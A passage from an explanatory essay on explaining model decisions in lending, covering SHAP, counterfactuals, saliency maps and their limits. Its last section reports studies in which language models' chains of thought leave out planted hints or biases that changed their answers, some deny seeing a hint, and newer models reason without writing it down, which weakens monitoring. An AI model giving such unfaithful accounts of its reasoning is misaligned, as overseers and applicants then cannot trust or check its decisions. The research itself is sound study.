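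The main practical obstacle is the number of scores required. Two inputs require four scores, and each further input doubles the number, so twenty inputs require more than a million. Grouping related inputs reduces the number. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) sorts a credit record into six groups, which takes 64 runs of the model for each reference case, or 3,200 runs for an applicant compared with 50 others. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead estimates the Shapley values by scoring only some of the combinations. It fits a weighted sum to the scores, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the answer approaches the Shapley values. Like LIME, it works on any model that the user can run, though it also needs the background data. TreeSHAP, a much faster version for boosted trees, uses the structure of the trees and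 so requires the model itself.

### What Ruth's attribution leaves out

Ruth needs 15 more points to get the loan. She would score 65 with Tom's income and her own utilisation, or 60 with his utilisation and her own income, so either change would be enough. Nobody could tell this from the figures −17.5 and −12.5.

A reader who adds back the 12.5 points for utilisation gets 52.5 and wrongly concludes that paying off debt would not get Ruth the loan. The mistake comes from how the method treats combinations. By itself, Ruth's income takes 10 points off Tom's score, and her utilisation takes off 5. The other 15 points are lost only when low income and high utilisation occur together. The Shapley value assigns half of those 15 points to each input, but changing either input would recover all of them.

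The calculation divides the gap correctly, but Ruth wants to know how to close it.

### Dependence on the reference case

Now suppose the lender compares Ruth with Vera instead of Tom. Vera earns slightly less than Tom but uses very little of her credit limit, and she scores 90.

| | Compared with Tom | Compared with Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case: income and utilisation | €40,000 and 30% | €38,000 and 5% |
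| Score of the reference case | 70 | 90 |
| Score with only Ruth's income put in | 60 | 80 |
| Score with only Ruth's utilisation put in | 65 | 62 |
| Ruth's own score | 40 | 40 |
| Shapley value of income | −17.5 | −16 |
| Shapley value of utilisation | −12.5 | −34 |

Ruth's main problem is her income when she is compared with Tom, but it is her utilisation, by a wide margin, when she is compared with Vera. Ruth's figures and the lender's model are the same in both columns, and each set of values adds up to the gap between Ruth and the person she is compared with. A lender could therefore choose which reason to give by changing the comparison.

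Sudjianto and Burakov show a similar reversal in simulated credit-bureau records scored with boosted trees. One declined applicant had recently been 90 days late on a payment and was using 53% of the available credit. The researchers first compared this applicant with 50 chosen at random from those who had narrowly passed. Missed payments were the leading factor, and credit use counted for almost nothing because the comparison group also used 53% on average. They then compared the applicant with the 50 most similar applicants who had narrowly passed. All of these had missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so credit use became the leading factor. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large, so it shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often.

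Even when anyone can read the formula behind a score, the explanation can change with the comparison group. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives the example of a score equal to 5/3 of wages plus 2/3 of savings. For the same customer, wages are the most favourable factor when compared with all customers, but the most unfavourable when compared with those who repaid their loans.

Setting every input to zero does not avoid the choice of comparison, because zero can be an arbitrary point on a scale, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out. In Ruth's case, it would mean comparing her with someone who has no income and no debt. An average applicant is a more sensible comparison, though perhaps no real person resembles the average.

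Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, treat every attribution as a contrast with a group of reference cases. The question being asked should determine that group, as *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) also argues. Someone who asks why the lender refused Ruth but accepted others needs a comparison with accepted applicants, while a regulator studying what is unusual about her might prefer a comparison with all applicants. But several groups can still be defensible. Tom and Vera both got their loans, so either could serve as the reference case, and US credit rules also describe more than one comparison. Anyone checking an attribution therefore needs to know the reference cases as well as the model.

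Two runs with the same background dataset can differ slightly because the software often draws random samples of reference cases and of combinations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats these as separate sources of variation. A larger sample reduces this noise but does not affect the choice between Tom and Vera.

### When inputs are correlated

Putting Ruth's income into Tom's case creates an artificial applicant who earns €24,000 and uses 30% of their credit limit. Many real people fit that description. But suppose the model also took the credit limit and the balance as separate inputs. Ruth owes €9,000 on a €10,000 limit, so her utilisation is 90%. An artificial applicant with her limit, her balance and Tom's 30% utilisation could not exist. The model would still produce a score, but the score might mean very little because no training example resembled this applicant.

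Correlated inputs cause a milder version of the same problem. People with high incomes tend to have high credit limits, so swapping one without the other creates applicants who are possible but rare. The user then has to decide which artificial cases to run.

One option is to swap inputs independently and accept that some of the resulting combinations will be unrealistic. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in terms of realistic combinations, but they let the user assume that inputs are independent to make the calculation easier. An advantage of swapping inputs independently is that an input the model ignores always gets a score of zero.

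The other option is to fill in missing inputs only with values that occur alongside the ones already fixed. If only Ruth's income is fixed, the software averages the scores of people who earn about what she does. The artificial cases are then realistic, but correlated inputs share the credit, and some of it can go to an input that the model never uses. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model squares one input and ignores another. The case being explained has an unusual value for each input, and these two values occur only together, so each input gets half of the total credit. They saw the same effect in a simple model of diabetes progression. It ignored seven of its ten inputs, but all seven still got some credit.

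This could matter a great deal in a discrimination case. If a lender's file includes an applicant's sex but the model does not use it, this kind of attribution could wrongly suggest that it does. Swapping inputs independently would correctly give sex an attribution of zero, though other inputs could still act as proxies for it. Independent swaps seem easier to defend in a refusal letter because they never attribute the score to an input the model did not use.

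Sudjianto and Burakov avoid the impossible cases by swapping limit, balance and utilisation as a single group. Their method gives one number for all three, so the lender must still work out whether to tell the applicant that the balance is too high or the limit too low. They do not check whether combinations across groups are plausible.

Two banks can both report "SHAP values" but have made different choices about how to replace feature values. Even TreeSHAP has several versions. *Explanation Shift* (2023), for example, uses one that follows the paths of the training data through the trees, which is closer to filling in realistic values than to swapping values independently.

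### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have got Ruth the loan, which the attribution did not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set out the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to give people like her an explanation they could use without having to learn how the model works.

The software looks for an artificial applicant x′ who is as close as possible to Ruth, x, but gets the target score y′, here 55. It solves

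min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the score moves away from the target, and the second is the distance from Ruth's data. A higher λ gives the first term more weight relative to the second. The software starts with a low λ and finds the best x′, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to 55.

There may be several solutions. Suppose Ruth would reach 55 if either her utilisation fell to 45% or her income rose to €34,000. To compare changes in different units, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between an applicant's value and the median. If that is €8,000 for income and 25 percentage points for utilisation, the pay rise has a distance of 1.25 and the debt reduction 1.8, so the software would recommend the pay rise. Ruth might find it far easier to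 pay off some of her debt, but the formula doesn't account for ease unless someone adds it.

The explanations depend heavily on how distance is measured, as an experiment with data on law students shows. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the software gave students races of 0.3 or −0.4, although race was coded only as 0 for white and 1 for black. When the researchers restricted race to those two values, the software produced impossible earlier grades, including −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing each variable's distance by its median absolute deviation produced usable statements, in which earlier grades stayed the same and only the exam score and sometimes race changed.

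In the examples they published, both black students' counterfactuals included being white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because it describes only one way to get a different result. For this reason, and because someone may be unable to make the change a counterfactual proposes, the authors recommend giving people several different ones. DiCE, the counterfactual software that XAI-Arena counts among the widely used methods, takes its name from "diverse counterfactual explanations".

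The method also treats inputs as if each could change without affecting the others. Its inventors defend this partly by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to find errors in their data, and that an error in one entry is little evidence of an error in another. That is reasonable for Dana, who had a single wrong entry in her file, but less so when a counterfactual is used as advice. If Ruth took a better-paid job to raise her income, her length of employment would reset to zero, and a lender whose model also used that input might refuse her because of it.

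Counterfactuals need no reference case, but they require similar choices about the target score and how to measure distance. For neural networks, the search normally uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input and require access to the model's internals. Boosted trees have no useful gradients, so the software must try many candidates or use the structure of the trees. Each person needs a separate search, and usually several from different starting points, because a search can stop at a change that is larger than necessary. These searches can also produce the several counterfactuals that the paper recommends.

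### Saliency maps for images

Unlike income or utilisation, a single pixel in an X-ray is not meaningful by itself, so explanations for images are usually pictures. A saliency map highlights the pixels to which the model's output is most sensitive. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) described the basic version.

Their method starts with the network's score for one label, such as "dog". Near a particular image I, it approximates that score by a straight-line formula:

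S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I

The vector w contains one gradient for each pixel, or three for a colour image. The software ignores each gradient's sign, keeps the largest of the three if the image is in colour, and displays the result as brightness. A small change to a pixel displayed as bright would alter the score a lot.

This requires access to the network's internals but little computation, because it takes only a single backward pass through the network, an operation that developers repeat millions of times in training. Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps contained useful information by using them to locate objects in photographs, although the network had not been trained on object locations. The maps tended to highlight the object, but imprecisely. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner of that year's competition, which had been trained on marked locations.

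Sensitivity can differ from contribution, because changing a pixel slightly might have no effect when the score is already near its maximum, even if the pixel belongs to the region that raised it. Covering that whole region might have a large effect. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), relies on this. The software covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the score changes. It needs only the ability to run the model, but it takes one run per position, so covering each square of a 20-by-20 grid takes 400 runs. Someone also has to choose what to cover the square with, and a grey patch, for example, is a reference case in the same sense as Tom.

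Integrated gradients, a later method, also requires a reference case, often a black image. The software moves from the black image to the real one in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way, so that the values for all the pixels sum to the difference between the model's scores for the two images. The method also works on text. Of the 15 experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), six had used gradient methods such as this one, eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME.

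All these maps show which parts of the image contributed to the score or could change it, but the reader has to work out what the model responded to in those parts. If the map's bright area covers part of a lung on a chest X-ray, the model may have responded to a tumour, to a rib in front of the lung or to a fault in the image.

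## Can an explanation of an opaque model be trusted?

A lender can eventually compare its predictions with what borrowers did, at least for the borrowers it accepted. It can't check an explanation this way, because nobody knows the true reasons for an opaque model's output. Researchers have instead looked for signs that explanations are unreliable, such as two methods giving different reasons for the same output, or one method producing the same picture for a working model and a broken one. More recently, they have proved limits on what some explanations can reveal.

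### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, the best-known study of disagreement between explanation methods. Of the 25, 22 routinely used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They called it a disagreement when the methods picked different leading inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One data scientist had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

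The researchers then ran LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on models for four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 US criminal defendants by seven inputs. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse for loan applicants, who were described by 20 inputs, and worse still for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 leading words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed on which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that score single pixels showed almost no agreement (a correlation of 0.001).

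Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was offered, and one of the gradient methods only 7%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and almost as many concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the most plausible explanation, which may not be the most faithful. The study's most quoted figure, that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all, comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two tried to measure faithfulness.

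*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) later found a milder version of the problem in credit data. SHAP's and LIME's top ten inputs had eight in common, but in a different order. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A lender that reports only a few main reasons could therefore give different ones depending on the method. Averaging the two rankings would not help, because the result depends on how the lender scales the numbers.

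*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by arguing that most reported disagreements come from comparing different quantities, which shouldn't be expected to match. On this view, a disagreement points to a fault only if both methods use the same reference case and the same artificial cases. This is a fair point about the mathematics, but an applicant who reads that income was the main reason won't know which quantity the lender calculated.

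Explanations also differ between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare models that made the same prediction for the same case. In 76.8% of pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three most important inputs. With census data on income, for example, a person's sex could be among the top three for one model but not for another. Both explanations may be faithful, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. A lender's choice between equally accurate models can therefore change the explanations it gives for its decisions.

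*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for strongly correlated inputs. If two inputs carry almost the same information, equally accurate models can rely mainly on either one. A ranking of the inputs by importance therefore cannot both be faithful to every model and stay the same when the lender retrains, unless it leaves those two inputs unranked.

### Small changes in the input

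In 2018 David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola showed that a slight change to an input can drastically alter its explanation even when the prediction stays the same. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that better methods cannot fix this instability, because it follows from approximating a complex model with a simple one. That goes too far, because instability is a defect only when it comes from the explanation method rather than the model. If Ruth's score rises steeply at her income but is flat just above it, a faithful explanation should change there too.

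Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept a model fixed and grouped one input, age, into bands. The attribution Kernel SHAP gave to age changed by more than its random variation in all six versions of the experiment. In between 45% and 94% of cases, attribution changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of inputs barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated the calculation, so any effect of the grouping was harder to detect. A refusal letter that names three main factors would usually stay the same after such a change, but one that gives the points for each factor might not.

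### Tests with a scrambled model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Since the weights contain everything a network has learned, its maps should change. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which produces coarser maps from one of the network's last layers. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without any trained model.

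In a second test, the researchers trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but could only guess at new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in a handwritten zero. With integrated gradients, the signs of the pixel values changed in both tests, but the outline of the object remained visible, so an analyst could easily mistake the map of a useless network for a real explanation. The outline comes partly from the image itself. The effect was strongest in images with an empty background, where a method that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value will trace the object whatever the network has learned.

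*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods in these experiments as having fully passed. Researchers now run the tests on their own new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing shows only that a map depends on the model, which is a minimal requirement. GradCAM passed, but it was one of seven methods that did significantly worse than radiologists in a 2022 benchmark on chest X-rays, described in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). A poor result in that comparison could mean either that the map is bad or that the model relies on the wrong part of the image.

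The same problem occurs with tabular data. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier that detected breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same type of classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

### Why the same attribution can fit opposite models

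Ruth might infer from her attribution that earning more should help, because income counted against her. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference is unsafe for any method that is both complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the whole gap in scores, as Ruth's did. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's number depends only on that input's function.

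For example, suppose a lender scores people on income alone and might be using any of three models. Tom is again the reference case.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at €24,000 (Ruth) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Score at €27,000 | 46 | 34 | 46 |
| Score at €40,000 (Tom) | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| Attribution for income | −30 | −30 | −50 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between Ruth's and Tom's scores, however the model scores the incomes between theirs. Models A and B therefore give the same attribution, although a €3,000 raise would add six points to Ruth's score under A and subtract six under B. The raise would have the same effect under C as under A, but these two models give different attributions because they score Tom differently.

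The general proof does the same for any attribution and any behaviour close to Ruth's case. It leaves the model alone there and bends it elsewhere until the attribution has the required value. Linearity makes it possible to do this for one input at a time. Now suppose someone has to decide from the attribution alone whether a raise would increase or reduce the score. Call their chance of recognising a model that reduces it the sensitivity, and their chance of recognising one that increases it the specificity, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

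sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

The theorem applies to models, such as neural networks, whose behaviour can change freely as inputs move away from the person's case, but not to a plain weighted sum, for which an attribution gives the right direction. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tried to predict from the attributions whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The experiments did not include boosted trees, so they are weaker evidence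 about lending.

The researchers recommend running the model again with changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to any of ten inputs. If the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate, this test would detect a small effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A single run would show what one particular raise would do for Ruth, but only the lender can do it.

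### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly whether an explanation reveals anything about a model that the prediction alone does not. They start with all the models a lender might be using, such as all decision trees. Ruth's score of 40 rules out every tree that would have given her a different score. An explanation is informative if it further narrows the possible scores of other applicants. More precisely, for a random sample of applicants, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a combination of scores that was still possible given Ruth's score alone.

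Common methods fail this test unless the models are simple. SHAP values are uninformative if the model may be a decision tree with any number of successive questions, and gradients are uninformative if it may be any smooth function. Ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative in both cases.

Suppose the lender tells Ruth that with an income of €35,000 she would score 57 and get the loan. A sufficiently deep tree could have a branch just for people like her who earn between €34,990 and €35,010, and refuse everyone who earns more or less. Whichever other applicants Ruth asks about, some tree gives them any chosen scores and still gives her 57 at €35,000, so she has learned only about one hypothetical applicant. The proof for SHAP similarly gives each sampled applicant their own branch, too small to affect Ruth's SHAP values. More explanations do not help, because the result holds for any finite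 number of them.

A guarantee about the model changes this. If the lender can guarantee that the score never moves by more than 2 points per €1,000 of income, Ruth knows that any income between €34,000 and €36,000 would give her at least 55 points, enough for the loan. Similarly, SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth, and gradients do if they cannot change too quickly. A counterfactual needs no such guarantee if the lender can prove that it is the smallest change that works, because every smaller change must then lead to a refusal. The search software in use doesn't prove that the counterfactuals it finds are the smallest.

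"Informative" is a weak standard, however. For trees of depth K, the proof that SHAP is informative relies on samples of at least 2^K points. A tree of depth six requires only 64, but a thousand such trees, rewritten as a single tree, could be thousands of questions deep, and the proof would then require more applicants than any lender has. The negative results are also limited, because they concern only what Ruth can conclude with certainty. A lender has little reason to build a tree that singles out a €20 band of income, so an explanation might still make some models much more likely than others. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions about likelihood to future research.

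### The party that chooses the explanation

These proofs apply even to a lender that computes its explanations honestly. Bordt and colleagues consider what happens when the lender has something to lose. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as Dana's dispute with her bank. Dana is questioning the bank's decision, but the bank chose the model and also selects the explanation method, its settings and the reference cases.

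Their experiments show how much explanations of the same decision can vary. On a public dataset of German loan applicants, a common type of opaque model allowed more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a simpler model that had reached the same decision. In a small artificial example with two groups of people, using everyone as the reference instead of the person's own group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

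A bank that would rather not discuss postcodes can use this freedom to look for a recognised method that ranks income first, without stating anything false. A firm can also go further and deliberately make a discriminatory model look fair.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations, because anyone able to check them against the model can run the model and test its decisions directly. This is convincing for a discrimination claim, which the examiner can test by changing an applicant's details. But Dana can't run the model, so unless someone examines it for her, she has to choose between an unverified explanation and none. Her interests and the bank's also partly overlap. If the bank refuses her because of a wrong employment record, it loses a good customer, so it has some reason to want the error found.

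### A ranking against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, take a more favourable view of SHAP. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on aspects of faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, and weighted the ratings by what they thought each part of the Act requires. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the authors revised all of them in light of published research.

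SHAP scored highest for Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which gives a short if-then rule that usually leads to the same result, scored 0.68, and LIME scored lowest with 0.40. SHAP also scored highest for the Act's rules on technical documentation and on information for deployers.

SHAP leads the ranking largely because it got full marks for identifying the inputs that matter and leaving out those that don't. That rating is generous, because some versions of SHAP credit inputs the model never uses, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP was close to guessing when used to tell whether an output responds to an input. The authors checked that moderate changes to the legal weights left the ranking the same, but did not vary the ratings themselves. They also warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The ranking may help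 a company choose between methods, but a court cannot use it to decide whether any of them is good enough.

### The case for using them anyway

The methods are easiest to defend as tools for developers. A misleading explanation wastes some of a developer's time, but the developer can check it by changing the data and running the model again. LIME was useful in this way on the religion classifier that relied on message headers. Bordt and colleagues accept this use, as do Günther and colleagues.

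*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also treats explanations as one of several signals for debugging and validation, and describes a way to train neural networks so that different explanation methods agree more often. This agreement is reassuring if the training has made the model simpler. Otherwise, the methods may share the same error.

When a company explains its decisions to outsiders, the best reply to Bordt and colleagues is to take away its choice of how to produce the explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist for reporting how a firm produced an attribution. It also proposes a procedure for investigating disagreements between methods, which starts by checking whether they explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way. A regulator could go further by prescribing the method, settings and reference cases for all lenders, and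 making them publish the results of repeated runs and randomisation tests. Ruth's lender could then no longer compare her with both Tom and Vera and report whichever result it preferred.

Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can exclude unreasonable methods and that good default settings exist in some cases. They object that no test can show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct, and that the lender would still choose the model. Fixed rules would nevertheless make different lenders' refusals comparable. But they would not make an attribution reliable as advice, so the lender would still have to run its model with the higher income to tell Ruth whether a raise would help.

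## Can a language model explain its own decision?

Unlike a boosted-tree model, a language model writes reasons when someone asks. It also reads ordinary text, so a bank could give it Dana's whole file, including her payslips and a letter about the merger. The model might then work out that her employer had only changed its name. If the refusal puzzled her, she could ask the model what it meant, or whether the bank would have approved a smaller loan.

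The same flexibility lets the model respond to things the bank didn't intend it to consider, such as the tone of Dana's letter or what her first name suggests about her background. A scorecard ignores both unless someone assigns them points. Nobody can list in advance everything in a letter that might affect a language model, so the bank may be tempted to rely on the model's own statement of its reasons.

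### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on all the text so far. Reasoning that it writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore affect the answer, while a justification written afterwards cannot. Developers train some models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought.

When someone asks for a justification, the model has the case and the decision in its input and writes text that fits both. It may draw on traces of the earlier computation, but nothing ensures that it does. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says these explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also notes that answers and explanations can vary between runs on the same input, and that removing a comma can change an answer.

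A chain of thought can be unfaithful too. The model may settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it. Or it may need the written steps to reach its answer but also be influenced by a fact they leave out. For example, a model might need to write out Dana's annual pay, yet also let her name influence its choice between "approve" and "refuse" without mentioning it. Training can make this worse. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding answers for looking good to people may also shape the reasoning, since many of the same weights produce both.

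Testing whether a model's explanation is faithful takes an experiment, not just a careful reading. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow a chain of thought and whether it contains all the steps the answer needed, but treats faithfulness as a separate matter. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple experiment that tests it. A model judges the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and explains its verdict. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the verdict changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

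### Tests with planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version of this experiment in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a particular answer, such as worked examples in which (A) was always correct. When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points over 13 kinds of task. The chains of thought almost never mentioned the hint and gave reasons for the wrong option. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint, even though the hint had changed their answers.

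*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the test on reasoning models, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not evidence of a more faithful one.

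Reasoning models usually produce a chain of thought before their reply to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 openly available models. In 55.4% of cases, only the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did. These chains of thought acknowledged the hint much more often than those in Anthropic's test, though the models and hints differed. An applicant would probably see only the reply, which did not acknowledge the hint in about two thirds of cases. A court that wants the model's stated reasons should therefore also ask for the chain of thought, if the bank has kept it.

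### Loans, job applications and diagnoses

Researchers have found similar omissions in decisions more realistic than quizzes with hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as loan officers, recruiters and university admissions officers. A separate language model read a few applications and suggested details that might sway a decision. Software then produced two versions of each application that differed in one such detail. The researchers counted a detail as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

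Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. When changing the religion changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one case, it rejected one version of an application because the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other because good credit outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would have looked reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

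These shifts are small, so they don't show that the stated reasons are wrong for most applicants. The loan applications were synthetic. A rewrite can also change more than the intended detail, so the researchers discarded 42% of the suggested details. The method misses any influence that the first language model doesn't suggest. Still, a lender could not have found the preference for minority religions by reading the model's explanations.

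Some models mention sensitive details more often than others. GPT-4.1 cited one detail related to race in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. Grok sometimes wrote that an applicant's background was irrelevant to the loan. That claim needs testing as much as an explanation that doesn't mention the applicant's background.

The direction of a bias can change from one model to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models as recruiters, with over 24,000 paired job postings for each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models released since 2024 favoured women or showed no gap. The racial gap also reversed, reaching 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. An employer that replaces a model it has tested therefore has to test the new one too.

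Some researchers had hoped that chains of thought would be reliable on problems too hard to solve without them. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with thyroid diagnoses. They selected cases where a small model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the text could not merely justify an answer the model already had. They ran the model at least 1,000 times on a patient's file, removed one fact, and ran it again. If p₁ is the proportion of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the proportion without it, the fact must have influenced at least

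(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers. If the model were right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, for example, that would be a fifth.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a note about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never used either fact. Both facts made the correct diagnosis more likely, so leaving them out is not evidence of prejudice, but a doctor checking the reasoning would not have known they mattered.

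This method measures how a fact influences answers over many runs, but it cannot show whether a particular answer depended on that fact. If a bank ran Dana's application 1,000 times with her employment record and 1,000 times without it, it would learn how much the record changed her chance of a loan, but not whether the record caused her refusal. The bank could run this check for one disputed fact, but testing many facts for many people would take much more computing. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of processor time in all, on models far smaller than the leading ones.

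A chain of thought can be useful even if it is a poor record of how the model reached its decision. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) tested models on simulated emergency triage, where a model ranks patients by urgency, and found significantly less demographic bias, and sometimes none, when the models reasoned in writing first. A hospital might reasonably want written reasoning for that benefit alone.

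### Evidence that stated reasons carry information

The Harvard group's test of faithfulness, which counts how often an explanation predicts the model's other decisions, gives a more favourable result. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models tried to predict another model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A model's stated reasons therefore reveal something about how it decides, but an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the one fact that mattered to Dana.

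Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried a check that an applicant could almost carry out alone. Small language models answered quiz questions by choosing between short profiles of people or films, then named a fact they said was missing from a profile they had rejected. Rastogi added the fact and asked again. In one of the three parts of the main experiment, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile. The other two parts did not confirm the effect. More worryingly, in about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact that the model had called missing. Dana could spot such an error by comparing the explanation with her file.

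Researchers have also proposed comparing a model's stated reasons with SHAP's explanation, as *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does for loan decisions. A mismatch would justify investigating, but it would not show which explanation was wrong, because SHAP can mislead too.

### How much reasoning newer models leave unwritten

Newer models can do more without writing anything down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties oversight depends on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they expected.

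AISI used maths problems to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous limit was about 6 minutes. Maths and lending are different tasks, but a model with that ability probably doesn't need a chain of thought to decide an ordinary loan application. It could decide first and then write reasoning to fit the decision.

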